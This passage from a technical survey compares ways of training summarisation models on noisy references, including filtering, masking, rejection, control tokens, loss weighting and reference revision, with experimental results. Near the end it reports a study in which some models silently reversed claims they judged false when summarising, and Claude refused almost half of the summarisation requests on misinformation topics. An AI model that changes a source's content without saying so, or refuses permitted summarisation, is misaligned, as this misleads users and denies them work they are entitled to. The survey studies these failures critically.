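| ASSET | 17.0% | 14.2% | 6.9% | 12.8% | 22.3% |
| CNN/DailyMail | 68.1% | 58.8% | 61.3% | 32.0% | 66.7% |
| XSum | 76.9% | 72.6% | 75.5% | 70.0% | 69.3% |

The best evidence for deleting unsupported sentences rather than dropping whole pairs comes from CNN/DailyMail. Deleting sentences kept 99% of the pairs and more than halved the rate of unsupported entities, while dropping pairs discarded a third of the data and changed almost nothing. Length may explain some of the improvement, since a network trained on shortened references may write shorter summaries, which have fewer chances to include an unsupported entity. But ROUGE also rose, from 29.9 to 34.5, so summary quality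 doesn't seem to have fallen.

XSum references have only one sentence, so dropping pairs and deleting sentences have nearly the same effect there. The two rules left 110,754 and 110,745 pairs, and the resulting rates of unsupported entities differ by 0.7 points, which gives a rough idea of how much such figures vary by chance. On Cochrane, where references are long, dropping pairs left only 245 of 3,568. It still gave a lower rate of unsupported entities than deleting sentences, but ROUGE fell from 44.7 with all pairs to 31.9. Truncation by entity loss gave an even lower rate, but ROUGE fell to 21.8.

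These rates are useful mainly for comparing methods. The matching program flagged 74 of 100 CNN/DailyMail test references, whereas Hasan and colleagues' judges found extra information in about a quarter. Many of the flagged entities must therefore be supported in a form the program can't match.

### Silencing single words

A sentence with one unsupported name is still mostly sound, so Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, remove only the individual unsupported words from the loss. Their checker, dependency-arc entailment (DAE), splits a reference into arcs (grammatical links between pairs of words) and predicts whether the source supports the relation each arc expresses. They trained it on 2,000 XSum summaries in which people had marked the unsupported words.

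Each word i in a reference then gets a mask Mᵢ. The mask is 0 if any arc that includes the word is unsupported, and 1 otherwise. The training loss becomes

loss(d, s) = −Σᵢ Mᵢ log p(sᵢ | d, s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁)

A mask of 0 on "Thursday" removes that word's term from the training loss, so the network isn't trained to predict it but still learns from the rest of the headline. Since an arc joins two words, an unsupported arc masks both, even though one of them may be accurate.

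To test this, Goyal and Durrett took a BART model already trained on XSum and trained it further on 50,000 pairs in three ways.

| Further training | Unsupported words (DAE) | Summaries with an error (DAE) | Human factuality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard loss | 32.2% | 74.0% | 37.4 |
| Loss truncation | 31.1% | 70.9% | 39.1 |
| DAE mask | 23.7% | 61.4% | 46.5 |

The DAE columns are weak evidence because DAE also chose the masks. The human scores are independent of DAE. Seven people judged each summary of 50 articles as factual or not, and the score is the percentage of "factual" judgements. A gain of 9 points is encouraging, but 50 articles is a small sample.

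Wan and Bansal (2022), in *FACTPEGASUS*, repeated the experiment with a smaller BART model as a baseline for their own system. On XSum, masking cut DAE's word error from 12.4% to 4.8%, but the score from FactCC, a checker not used in the masking, rose only from 24.0 to 25.4. The FactCC score rose from 55.7 to 59.6 on Gigaword and fell from 99.1 to 98.9 on WikiHow, a collection of how-to articles.

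Human ratings on 100 XSum articles supported the more modest reading. The factuality score rose from 24.7 to 32.0, about as much as in Goyal and Durrett's study. The informativeness score barely changed, from 61.3 to 61.7, as one would expect if masking removes the errors without affecting what the model learns about content.

Masking has a weakness, though, because the masked word is still part of the context for every later word. A network trained on the Archibald reference would still learn to write "in two nights" in a sentence that already mentions Paris, though it should never mention Paris at all. Masking also doesn't teach the network what belongs in the gap. Huang and colleagues' 2025 experiment with GPT-4o's marks partly addresses this by penalising the marked words instead of ignoring them, but a penalty doesn't supply the right word either.

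### Letting the network reject a word

A summary can go wrong before it reaches the unsupported word. *Learning with Rejection for Abstractive Text Summarization* (Cao, Dong and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an XSum article about a cancer research centre in Manchester, which mentions funding but no amount. The six most probable summaries from a standard BART model all state that the university has been awarded a sum of money, but they give six different sums between £1.2m and £5m. The reference summary gives £12.8m. The error starts when the model writes "has been awarded £", because any amount that follows must be a guess.

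Cao and colleagues add one extra option to the vocabulary, which means "reject". If rᵢ is the probability of rejection at position i, the loss at that position is

−(1 − rᵢ) log [p(sᵢ) / (1 − rᵢ)] − α log(1 − rᵢ)

The fraction in square brackets is the probability of the reference word among the ordinary words. A higher rᵢ shrinks the first term, which reduces the penalty for failing to predict a word, but it also increases the second term. Cao and colleagues keep rᵢ at zero for the first part of training, then apply the new loss only to entities.

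If H, the average log loss over the ordinary words in some context, is no more than α, the best rejection probability rᵢ is zero. Otherwise it is 1 − α/H. With α = 1, as in the main experiments, a funding amount with an average loss of 4 would get a rejection probability of 0.75, while "Thursday", with an average loss of 0.50, would get zero. The method therefore catches details that are hard to guess but misses unsupported ones that are easy to guess. Like loss truncation, it can also reject supported details that are hard to guess, and Cao and colleagues accept that these may include correct figures that take arithmetic to work out.

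The finished model never writes the reject symbol. When it ranks candidate summaries, it subtracts a penalty, scaled by λ, for words at positions where rejection was likely. In the Manchester case, the top-ranked summary is faithful but no longer mentions the money, reporting only that details of the new centre have been revealed.

On 3,000 XSum test articles, rejection training alone raised the share of summaries that DAE accepts from 34.6% to 39.1%, with ROUGE-1 unchanged at 45.1. A strong penalty (λ = 5) raised the share to 43.4% but lowered ROUGE-1 to 41.4. Loss truncation with c = 0.7 reached 38.8% with a ROUGE-1 of 42.7. A version that skips single words instead of whole pairs reached 41.7%, but ROUGE-1 fell to 35.5.

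Cao and colleagues also asked people to compare summaries of 150 articles for faithfulness. The judges preferred the rejection model's summaries in 39% of cases and standard BART's in 23%. Against the word-level form of truncation, the rejection model led by 32% to 26%, or about 48 wins to 39, which could easily be chance.

Another test used summaries in which annotators had labelled every entity. The model rejected 78% of the entities that were unsupported and wrong, a quarter of those that were unsupported but true, and 13% of those that the source supported. Doubling α made the model reject fewer entities, so it kept more of the true ones but rejected only 69% of the wrong ones.

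### Labelling and weighting the pairs

Control tokens add a label to the source and leave the loss function unchanged. *Controlled Hallucinations* (Filippova, 2020) applied them to WikiBio, where the source is a table of facts about a person and the reference is a sentence from a Wikipedia biography. According to earlier work that Filippova cites, 62% of these references contain extra information. Filippova scored every pair for unsupported content, divided the scores into five bands and put a tag for each pair's band in front of its source. The network was trained on all the pairs, and afterward it was always given the tag for the band with the least unsupported content.

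Filippova tried two ways of scoring references. The simpler is the share of words in the reference that don't occur in the source. The other compares two networks of the same design, only one of which is given the source. A word counts as unsupported if the network with the source fails to predict it and gives it a lower probability than the network without. This method can accept words that the source implies but doesn't contain. For example, one reference calls Ozren Nedoklan a Yugoslav footballer and manager, though the table lists neither his occupation nor his nationality. Word overlap gives the reference a bad score, but the network comparison counts none of its words as unsupported, presumably because his clubs and his years as a manager make the description predictable.

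Three people rated the output for each of 200 tables. The share of fully faithful sentences was 51% for the ordinary network, 76% with tags based on word overlap and 66% with tags based on the two networks. The ordinary network's output contained 4.5 facts from the table on average, compared with 4.3 with the word-overlap tags and 4.5 with the two-network tags, so faithfulness improved with little or no loss of content.

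Filippova also trained a network on only the cleanest fifth of the pairs by word overlap, which are the pairs that carry the cleanest tag. This network scored 76.3 for precision and 37.7 for recall on an automatic measure that checks output against both table and reference, while the tagged network scored 79.5 and 40.9. Both generate in the style of the same clean fifth, so the tagged network must have learned something useful from the other four-fifths. This is perhaps the most direct evidence for keeping every pair. However, the network was small and had no pretraining, and a large pretrained model may have less to learn from the noisy pairs.

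Aharoni and colleagues simplified the scheme to two labels for XL-Sum. They labeled a pair "entailed" if their entailment model gave it a probability above 0.5 and "not entailed" otherwise, and always requested "entailed" when generating. Both this method and filtering improved faithfulness over training without labels.

The "Thursday" example shows how labeling pairs can replace filtering them. Of the 100 headlines, the checker accepted 74, of which 2 ended with "Thursday", and rejected 26, of which 18 did. The best probability for "Thursday" is 2/74 under the label "entailed", the same as after filtering, and 18/26 under "not entailed". The model can still use the 26 rejected headlines to improve at what both labels share, such as grammar and the choice of topic.

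This assumes that the network keeps the two labels perfectly apart. Aharoni and colleagues warn that control tokens may be more sensitive than filtering to the checker's mistakes, because the noisy pairs stay in the training data. If the labels are often wrong, the network will tend to rely on them less, and patterns from the "not entailed" pairs can appear in the summaries it produces when given the "entailed" label.

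Later work changed how references are scored and how much text each label covers. *Generating Faithful Text From a Knowledge Graph with Noisy Reference Text* (2023) scores references with BARTScore, a measure based on a pretrained model, and combines the tags with contrastive learning, which trains a network to tell good outputs from bad. Contrastive learning alone was not enough, because it used the noisy references as its good examples. *Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation* (2021) applies the control to single words rather than whole references. It also notes that ordinary data cleaning has been effective at reducing hallucinations on moderately noisy datasets. The argument for keeping every pair is therefore strongest where the data are very noisy.

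A graded score can also act on the loss directly. Qiu, Ziser and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multilingual Summarisation*, multiply each pair's loss by its faithfulness score z, a number between 0 and 1:

weighted loss(d, s) = z · loss(d, s)

Pair filtering is the special case in which z is always 0 or 1. If the 80 sound headlines in the example each score 0.9 and the 20 with "Thursday" each score 0.1, their total weights are 72 and 2, and the best probability for "Thursday" is again 2/74. But a pair with a weight of 0.1 also teaches only a tenth as much about style and content as it would at full weight, so weighting is closer to filtering than control tokens are.

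Qiu and colleagues used the method to train a summariser in English, then applied it to six other languages without further examples. Their score, mFACT, comes from a classifier trained on the combined results of four English checkers, translated into each language. The table compares the weighted loss with their unweighted baseline.

| Language | mFACT, unweighted | mFACT, weighted | ROUGE-1, unweighted | ROUGE-1, weighted |
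|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 39.6 | 43.2 | 29.6 | 31.2 |
| Spanish | 21.9 | 23.8 | 23.4 | 24.3 |
| Hindi | 28.4 | 28.5 | 25.5 | 24.5 |
| Turkish | 33.2 | 34.9 | 17.2 | 17.2 |
| Vietnamese | 36.6 | 38.3 | 27.2 | 27.8 |
| French | 38.7 | 36.8 | 26.0 | 27.7 |

The gains are small and uneven, even on a measure built from the same checkers as the weights. Human judges preferred the weighted model's summaries for faithfulness in all six languages, including French, where the mFACT score had fallen. But they compared only nine documents per language, so the French result may reflect noise in both measures as much as the effect of the method.

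### Subtracting what the noisy pairs teach

Choubey and colleagues use the noisy pairs as examples of what to avoid. They first train a base model on all the data. They then fine-tune one copy on a clean subset, which they call the expert, and another on a noisy subset, the anti-expert. If θ stands for the list of numbers that define a model, the final model is

θ_CaPE = θ_base + α(θ_expert − θ_anti-expert)

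Both copies start from the base model and train on the same kind of text, so much of their ability to write summaries should cancel out when one is subtracted from the other. The remaining difference should mostly concern faithfulness. The setting α controls how far to move in that direction. The final model takes no longer to run than the base model.

An unfaithful summary can have much in common with a good one. The anti-expert was fine-tuned on the XSum pairs with the most DAE errors, and only 18% of its summaries passed DAE, compared with 35% for the base model. Yet its ROUGE-1 fell only from 45.3 to 42.6.

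For the combined model, Choubey and colleagues chose α so that ROUGE-1 and the recall of reference entities would fall by no more than 1% on the validation data. On XSum, their best-balanced version raised entity precision from 63.8% to 68.2% and the share of summaries that pass DAE from 34.8% to 40.6%. On CNN/DailyMail, it raised the DAE pass rate from 75.0% to 83.0%. Setting α to 1 on XSum raised entity precision to 74.3% and the DAE pass rate to 48.8%, but ROUGE-1 fell to 43.6.

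Much of the benefit may come simply from training the base model further on clean pairs. The DAE-based expert, which is trained this way, passed DAE on 41.4% of its XSum summaries when used alone, slightly more than the balanced combination. Its ROUGE-1 was 44.8, against 45.1 for the combination. The expert chosen by entity precision had a ROUGE-1 of 44.5, compared with 41.7 for the BART model trained without the noisy pairs. Training on everything first and on clean pairs afterwards seems to avoid most of the loss in ROUGE from filtering, which is also the reasoning behind Kang and Hashimoto's hotstart.

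Human readers noticed less difference than the checkers measured. They judged the combined model's summary more faithful than the base model's in 19 of 100 XSum cases and less faithful in 14. On CNN/DailyMail the counts were 6 and 2. Qiu and colleagues also tried the method in their six languages, where it raised the average mFACT score only from 33.1 to 33.2.

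## The case for rewriting or replacing unsupported references

Filtering keeps only the clean pairs, while masking and control tokens let a network also learn from the clean parts of the rest. When nearly every reference is flawed, these methods may not leave enough good text to learn from. Adams, Shing and colleagues (2022) argue in *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* that it is better to repair the references in such cases. They keep every pair in the training data and use a second network to rewrite the sentences that the source doesn't support.

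Their dataset comes from MIMIC-III, a public collection of anonymised hospital records. When a patient leaves hospital, a doctor writes a paragraph on what happened during the stay and why. Adams and colleagues used this paragraph as the reference and the earlier notes from the same stay as the source. The average source has 29 notes and 703 sentences, and the average reference has 23.5 sentences. Only 60% of the diagnoses, drugs, tests and procedures in the references appear in the notes. This may be partly because MIMIC-III has no notes from outside intensive care, though references for patients who spent longer on other wards were no worse supported.

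The unsupported details are spread fairly evenly over the references. Fewer than 2,000 of the more than 45,000 references have no unsupported entities, so a filter that removed every reference with an unsupported entity would discard over 95% of the pairs. By comparison, Nan and colleagues' name filter discarded 34% of XSum.

### Training a network to repair sentences

Adams and colleagues matched each reference sentence with a few source sentences, usually no more than five. They counted it as supported if all its entities had a match in the source and its BERTScore precision was at least 0.75. (BERTScore compares words by the vectors that a language model gives them, so different words with similar meanings can match.) They found 417,318 supported sentences (41%) and 595,300 unsupported ones (59%). One unsupported sentence describes the removal of a chest tube "without complications". The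 removal is in the notes, but there is nothing in them about whether complications occurred.

Nobody had written correct versions of the 595,300 bad sentences, so a reviser had no examples to learn from. Adams and colleagues worked around this by damaging good sentences and training a network to undo the damage.

A network called ReDRESS produces the damaged sentences. During its training, a program deletes a stretch of words from a sentence and swaps k of its entities for others from a list of related terms. The network receives the altered sentence, the list and the number k, and learns to restore the original. To produce errors instead, Adams and colleagues leave the removed entities off the list, so the network has to choose others. They also enter k + 1 instead of k, which prompts an extra swap. In an invented example, "She received heparin for a clot in the heart" might become "She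 received warfarin for a clot in the lung". About 38% of the entities in the damaged sentences were unsupported, close to the 40% in the real references.

The reviser receives a damaged sentence along with the source sentences that support the original, and learns to produce the original. Because some references are too poorly supported to fix by changing a few words, other training examples use an unrelated sentence from the same reference as the input, and the reviser can only succeed by ignoring it and summarising the source. Negative examples have as their output either a damaged sentence or one that the accompanying source text doesn't support. If p is the probability of the output, the loss is −log p for a good example and −log(1 − p) for a negative one, so training makes the bad outputs less likely.

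An early version edited nearly correct sentences too much and badly wrong ones too little. Adams and colleagues therefore added two codes to control how heavily the reviser edits:

input fraction = share of the revision's words that come from the sentence it replaces

source fraction = share of the revision's words that occur in the matched source sentences

A ten-word revision that shares four words with the old sentence and nine with the source has an input fraction of 0.4 and a source fraction of 0.9, which means heavy editing. For real references, they set the input fraction to the share of the old sentence's words that occurred in the source, and varied the source fraction to get ten candidates for each sentence. The "less abstractive" version of the dataset uses the candidate with the highest BERTScore precision. The "more abstractive" version also penalises long copied passages.

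In the paper's opening example, according to the reference, a patient with a cough received two kinds of Robitussin, one of them with codeine. The notes mention the cough but neither medicine. According to the revision, she had a cough and was on BiPAP, a form of breathing support, when she arrived on the floor. But according to the notes, staff took her off BiPAP before transferring her, and she spent the night without it. The revision removed the two unsupported drugs but apparently introduced a false statement, which entity matching can't detect because every entity in it is in the source.

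### Comparing revision with filtering

Adams and colleagues trained the same summarisation model, a Longformer built for long inputs, on each version of the data. One filter removed references in which fewer than 75% of the words occurred in the source or more than 10% of the entities were unsupported. This left about 6,000 of 45,000 pairs. Another filter removed patients whose source had no admission note. For comparison, they tried control tokens, loss truncation, masking of unsupported entities, and a crude form of revision that replaced each unsupported sentence with the most similar sentence in the notes.

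The table gives three measures. The hallucination rate is the share of entities in the generated summary with no match in the source. Entailment is the share of the summary's sentences that an entailment model trained on medical text classifies as following from the source. Faithful-adjusted recall is the share of the reference's supported entities that the summary includes. If the source supports six of a reference's ten entities and the summary includes three of those six, its recall is 50%. Leaving out unsupported entities, which a model could only have guessed, therefore doesn't lower its recall.

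| Training data | Pairs | Hallucination rate | Entailment | Faithful-adjusted recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45,000 | 36.8% | 48.4% | 48.2% |
| Control tokens | 45,000 | 36.5% | 51.5% | 49.0% |
| Loss truncation | 45,000 before skipping | 36.3% | 51.7% | 47.4% |
| Unsupported entities masked | 45,000 | 33.8% | 55.0% | 47.7% |
| Filtered by admission note | 5,700 | 20.1% | 61.6% | 41.2% |
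| Filtered by support | 6,000 | 18.4% | 61.6% | 46.9% |
| Revised by copying | 45,000 | 5.4% | 78.6% | 52.4% |
| Revised, less abstractive | 45,000 | 3.8% | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| Revised, more abstractive | 45,000 | 5.6% | 76.3% | 57.1% |

Filtering the training data down to 13% of the pairs halved the hallucination rate and lowered recall by only 1.3 points. Control tokens, loss truncation and masking barely reduced hallucination, perhaps because there were too few clean references for these methods to work.

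Revision did much better than any of these methods on all three measures. The average reference originally had 50 entities, about 30 of which were supported. After the less abstractive revision, it had 29, nearly all supported. The network was therefore trained on about as many supported entities per reference as before, and almost no unsupported ones. BART accepts only 1,024 tokens, so it received just the source sentences that overlapped most with the reference, but its results showed the same pattern.

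Copying sentences from the notes achieves most of this improvement without a sophisticated reviser, but the copied references read worse. In one example, the model trained on them produced a summary with stray note headings and long lists of readings. Removing the editing codes also reduced entailment for the more abstractive version from 76.3% to 62.5%, about the same level as with filtering.

The automatic scores probably favour revision, because Adams and colleagues used entity matching to test whether sentences were supported and BERTScore to choose among revisions. They also asked a clinician to rate summaries for ten patients on a scale of 1 to 5, which took four days.

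| Clinician's rating | Original data | Filtered by support | Revised, more abstractive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency with source | 1.5 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Relevance | 2.2 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Fluency | 3.9 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| Coherence | 3.5 | 3.3 | 2.7 |

Here the advantage of revision over filtering shrinks to 0.3 points for consistency and 0.2 for relevance. Consistency ratings for the same system had a standard deviation of about 1, so ten patients are too few to establish a difference that small. Both methods were clearly more faithful than training on the original references. The model trained on filtered references wrote less fluently, as one might expect after only 6,000 examples, but there was no random-subset control to confirm that size was the reason. The model trained on revised references wrote less coherent summaries, probably because the reviser works on one sentence at a time, without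 information about where it belongs in the narrative.

*Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record* (Adams, 2024) gives another reason to put some weight on the clinician's ratings. Adams had experts mark errors in generated summaries and found that existing automatic metrics missed incorrect claims and critical omissions, even in summaries that copied heavily.

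### Repair by hand

Each reply in a conversation depends on the ones before it, so removing an unsupported reply leaves a gap, and removing every conversation that contains one may leave very little. For *FaithDial*, Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022) therefore had ten trained crowd workers edit Wizard of Wikipedia, a dataset in which one person asks about a topic and another, the "wizard", answers with the help of a short Wikipedia passage. The workers rewrote 84.7% of the wizard's replies, 21,447 in all, and changed 28% of the other speaker's lines, mostly because these no longer fitted. Only 20.9% of the original replies were faithful to the passage, compared with 94.4% in a sample of 500 edited ones.

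In one conversation, someone asks whether the wizard surfs. The wizard originally replies that it loves surfing, but in the edited reply it explains that it is a bot and can't surf, then describes surfing from the passage. A filter could have removed the original reply, but the network would then have had no example of what to say when the passage doesn't answer the question.

Dziri and colleagues trained T5, a pretrained text-generation model, separately on the original and edited conversations. Human judges found hallucinations in 55.8% of 200 replies after training on the original conversations and in 23.2% after training on the edited ones, even though the edited set was about a third of the size. Training on the original data with loss truncation gave 42.5%. The judges also rated the replies from edited data as more cooperative (3.63 out of 4, up from 2.97) and less dependent on copying.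 Training on the original conversations first and then the edited ones lowered the hallucination rate only slightly further, to 20.9%.

Repair works, and works better than loss truncation, but the experiment did not compare it with filtering. The experiment also shows how misleading an automatic checker can be when it learns from the same edits. Dziri and colleagues trained a checker to distinguish faithful replies, most of them edited, from unfaithful original ones. It flagged hallucinations in only 4.3% of T5's replies, while people found them in 23.2%, perhaps because it had partly learned to recognise the editors' style.

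Rewriting 21,447 replies takes a lot of work, but a large pretrained model may need far fewer examples. Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, repaired only 100. Their references were the plain-language instructions that doctors give patients who are leaving hospital, and the source was the doctor's account of the stay. Two medical students found 286 unsupported or contradicted details in the 100 references. Most were probably not mistakes, since doctors know things that aren't in that section of the record. The labelling took each student 30 hours, plus six to settle disagreements. At 18 minutes per reference, labelling a dataset of 45,000 would take one person 13,500 hours.

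Hegselmann and colleagues removed or replaced the marked details and fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on the result. They also prompted GPT-4 with five examples, either original or repaired. The students then checked summaries for 20 patients without knowing which model had written them.

| Model | Examples | Hallucinations per summary | Missing key facts per summary |
|---|---|---|---|
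| Llama 2 | 100 original | 2.60 | 3.77 |
| Llama 2 | 100 repaired | 1.55 | 3.73 |
| GPT-4 | 5 original | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4 | 5 repaired | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4 | none | 0.45 | 0.82 |

Llama's hallucinations fell by 40%, and it omitted no more of the important facts than before. But the counts vary widely between patients, and if the two sets of summaries were independent samples, a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in seven. GPT-4 made 14 errors in total with the original examples, 8 with repaired ones and 9 with none, so repair mainly undid the harm done by bad examples.

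A smaller model, trained on many thousands of the doctors' original summaries, had the highest ROUGE scores, but the students gave it a median of 3 out of 5 for consistency, the same as the doctors' summaries. Llama scored 4 after training on 100 examples that Hegselmann and colleagues had repaired and polished. This is probably because a pretrained model can already summarise and needs to learn only the format, while long training on the originals also teaches it their faults.

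If 100 examples are enough, discarding the rest should do much less harm. Hegselmann and colleagues drew their 100 from a pool of 26,178, so if even one reference in a hundred were clean, the pool would hold about 260 clean ones. Finding them would be difficult, because GPT-4 detected only about a fifth of the details that the students had marked in the doctors' summaries, and only a fifth of its own marks were right. Nobody compared 100 selected references with 100 repaired ones. The biomedical results of Paraskevopoulou and colleagues suggest that selection can be enough where a usable checker exists.

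### References written by a language model

Researchers can also replace all the human references with generated ones. Matsumaru and colleagues did this partly when they refilled their filtered data with generated headlines, and large language models have since made it practical for whole datasets.

*Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* builds on Hegselmann and colleagues' benchmark, where training on clinicians' references had raised a Llama model's hallucinations from 29 to 57. In the paper's alternative to those references, the model writes its own summary, a detector marks suspect passages, and the model revises them, sometimes over several rounds. With the better of two detectors, this reduced the count to 22. Revising without a detector gave 31, so the model couldn't reliably find its own errors. Training the model to prefer each revision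 to its first draft gave 15 hallucinations, without any revising at the time of use.

The figure of 15 came from using MedCat as the detector, a program that looks for medical terms in the summary that are missing from the notes. When Hegselmann and colleagues tested this approach on model-written summaries, only 3.4% of what it flagged matched the students' marks. It's surprising that training on such poor signals helped. Unsupported details fell from 21 to 7 while contradictions of the notes stayed at 8, so the model may have learned to avoid medical terms that don't appear in the notes. That would remove many invented details but wouldn't stop the model from misusing terms that do appear.

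For news, the 2025 dataset of Huang and colleagues shows that how well a replacement summary is supported depends heavily on the model that writes it. GPT-4o found inconsistencies in 70% of the XSum summaries by a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and in 25% of those by an 8-billion-parameter one. Human judges had found unsupported content in 55% to 77% of the journalists' references. The judges and criteria differ, but the larger model's summaries were probably better supported than the references they replaced. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not establish how reliable GPT-4o's labels are.

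Rejected synthetic answers can be repaired too. In *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation*, Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3 models of three sizes write questions and answers about passages from contracts, biomedical abstracts and Wikipedia. A larger model checked each answer against its passage and separately rated its general quality. When an answer failed the check against its passage, the program diagnosed the fault and generated a new answer with different settings, such as less randomness or more context. When an answer failed the quality check, another step rewrote it. With the 8-billion-parameter writer, these repairs rescued 72.7% of the rejected answers, while simply trying again rescued 34.6%.

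But rescuing more answers didn't always produce a better model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on each version of the data and compared its answers with held-out ones using ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words two texts share. With the smallest writer, filtering raised the score from 0.523 to 0.539, and repair gave almost the same score. With the largest, filtering raised it only from 0.573 to 0.576, and repair lowered it to 0.559. They warn that some of these differences may be noise. Still, choosing a better writer made a bigger difference than either filtering or repair.

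*TrueBrief* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) also damages good references on purpose, but uses the damaged versions as examples of what to avoid. On a faithfulness scale from 0 to 1, a model with half a billion parameters scored 0.77 with this method and 0.73 with ordinary fine-tuning. At 3 and 7 billion parameters there was no difference. The advantage of elaborate training data over plain fine-tuning seems to fade as models improve.

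Small models that rewrite documents still need close supervision. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes a 1-billion-parameter model that turned documents into questions and answers. An automatic judge found 34.8% of its output faithful to the document. Training the model for quality alone raised this to 55.0%, and adding a reward for faithfulness raised it to 96.1%. The 96.1% may be too high if the reward came from the same judge, but training for quality alone still left almost half the output unfaithful.

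### The writing model's own biases

A model trained on another model's summaries will also pick up that model's habits, some of which are harmless or even useful. In Hegselmann and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4 without examples averaged 165 words per patient summary, while the doctors' summaries in the wider dataset averaged 113. The extra length may help explain why GPT-4 missed so few key facts, but a hospital that wanted short instructions would have to ask for them.

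A more serious bias concerns claims the writer believes to be false. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (*Emergent Unfaithfulness*, 2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents that were identical except for their central claim, which most models would accept in one version and reject in the other. They asked 22 models and training checkpoints to summarise both. A faithful summary reports the claim either way, if necessary with a separate note that it is wrong. Every model did this less often for claims it would reject. The gap was 7 percentage points for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, 26 for the 70-billion-parameter version and 32 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

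Claude refused to summarize documents about misinformation and social bias almost half the time, which anyone assembling a dataset would notice. The changes made by Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, were harder to catch. After preference training, it reversed the claim in 46.9% of its summaries of such documents without mentioning the change. These documents are unusual, since each presents its claim as the finding of a large study. On political, historical and other subjects where models have no firm belief, nearly all the summaries were faithful when the models answered directly.

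The models that produce the fewest ordinary hallucinations may therefore be the most likely to correct a source without flagging the change. A good checker would reject a reversed claim because it contradicts the source. But that would remove the document from the training data, leaving the new model with few examples of how to report a claim that its teacher judged false. If the checker is a language model that also judges the original claim false, it might accept the change. Zahraei and colleagues used a language model to identify the altered summaries, but they gave it detailed instructions on what to look for, which an ordinary faithfulness prompt doesn't include.

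## Whether the filter causes the gain in faithfulness

Networks trained on filtered data usually score higher for faithfulness, but there are possible reasons besides cleaner references. Filtering also shrinks the training set, and a network may produce fewer unsupported statements because it has had less training. Scores may also rise because researchers often evaluate the output with the same checker that chose the data, as Matsumaru and colleagues did with their entailment ratio.

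A random-subset control tests the first explanation. A judge not used for filtering, either another checker or a person, tests the second. Two other studies are relevant to the choice of judge. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, trained a filtered model as a baseline for a different method. Chaudhury, Swaminathan and colleagues (2022), in *X-FACTOR*, filtered with one checker at a time and scored the results with several others. The table lists the controls in each of the main experiments on pair filtering.

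| Experiment | Random subset of equal size | Checker not used for filtering | Human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matsumaru and colleagues | No | Copied-word share only | 109 headlines per test set, after refilling |
| Nan and colleagues | No | No | No |
| Aharoni and colleagues | Yes | No | 4,500 summaries per model, none from the random subset |
| Guo and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Roit and colleagues | No | Yes | 100 summaries per model |
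| Chaudhury and colleagues | No | Yes | No |
| Paraskevopoulou and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |

### A random subset in 45 languages

Aharoni and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, on the XL-Sum data in 45 languages, counting Chinese and Serbian once for each script. To build their checker, they fine-tuned mT5-XXL, a pretrained multilingual network with 14 billion parameters, on 162,000 English entailment examples and another 37,000 in 15 languages. The checker estimates the probability that a reference summary follows from its article. They kept every pair with a probability above 0.5, about 48% of 1.1 million. The share kept varied widely between languages.

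They then fine-tuned mT5-XXL again, this time as a summariser, with one model for all 45 languages. They trained one version on every pair, one on the filtered pairs, and one on every pair with the "entailed" and "not entailed" labels described earlier. As controls, they trained two more versions on subsets with as many pairs in each language as had passed the filter. One subset was drawn at random, and the other consisted of the pairs whose references had the highest ROUGE score against their own source.

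During training they saved copies of each model, called checkpoints. For every model, they tested the checkpoint with the best ROUGE score on development data. For the three main models, but not the two controls, they also tested the checkpoint with the best entailment score on that data. In the table, the entailment score is the percentage of test summaries that the checker accepts, averaged over the languages.

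| Training data | Checkpoint chosen by | ROUGE-L | Entailment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | ROUGE | 33.65 | 64.40 |
| All pairs | Entailment | 33.18 | 67.82 |
| Overlap subset | ROUGE | 33.12 | 67.39 |
| Random subset | ROUGE | 33.44 | 69.62 |
| Filtered | ROUGE | 34.00 | 72.17 |
| Filtered | Entailment | 32.98 | 76.49 |
| All pairs, labelled | ROUGE | 33.00 | 72.17 |
| All pairs, labelled | Entailment | 33.28 | 71.38 |

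At the best-ROUGE checkpoints, filtering raised the entailment score by 7.8 points. Training on a random subset of the same size, as a control, raised it by 5.2 points, about two thirds as much. The filter's choice of pairs therefore accounts for only the remaining 2.6 points, even when the filter's own checker does the scoring.

The filtered model scored higher than the random one in 37 of the 45 languages. This is weaker evidence than 45 independent tests would give, because a single model covers all the languages and Aharoni and colleagues had the resources to train each version only once. A second run could shift the scores for most of the languages in the same direction.

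Choosing pairs by overlap did worse than choosing them at random. So any gain from the filter beyond the effect of dataset size does not seem to come just from preferring references that repeat the source's words.

The highest entailment score, 76.49, reflects a change of checkpoint as well as a change of data. All three main models reached their best entailment score well before their best ROUGE score. The model trained on every pair reached them after 3,600 and 15,000 steps, and the filtered model after 2,200 and 12,000. Using the earlier checkpoint raised the unfiltered model's entailment score by 3.4 points, from 64.40 to about 67.8. The filter's advantage is 8.7 points when both models are at their best-entailment checkpoints, and the 12.1-point gap between 76.49 and 64.40 also includes the gain from changing checkpoints.

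The model trained on the random subset has no matching checkpoint. If it had also gained 3.4 points from stopping earlier, it would have reached about 73, and the filtered model would have led by about 3.5 points.

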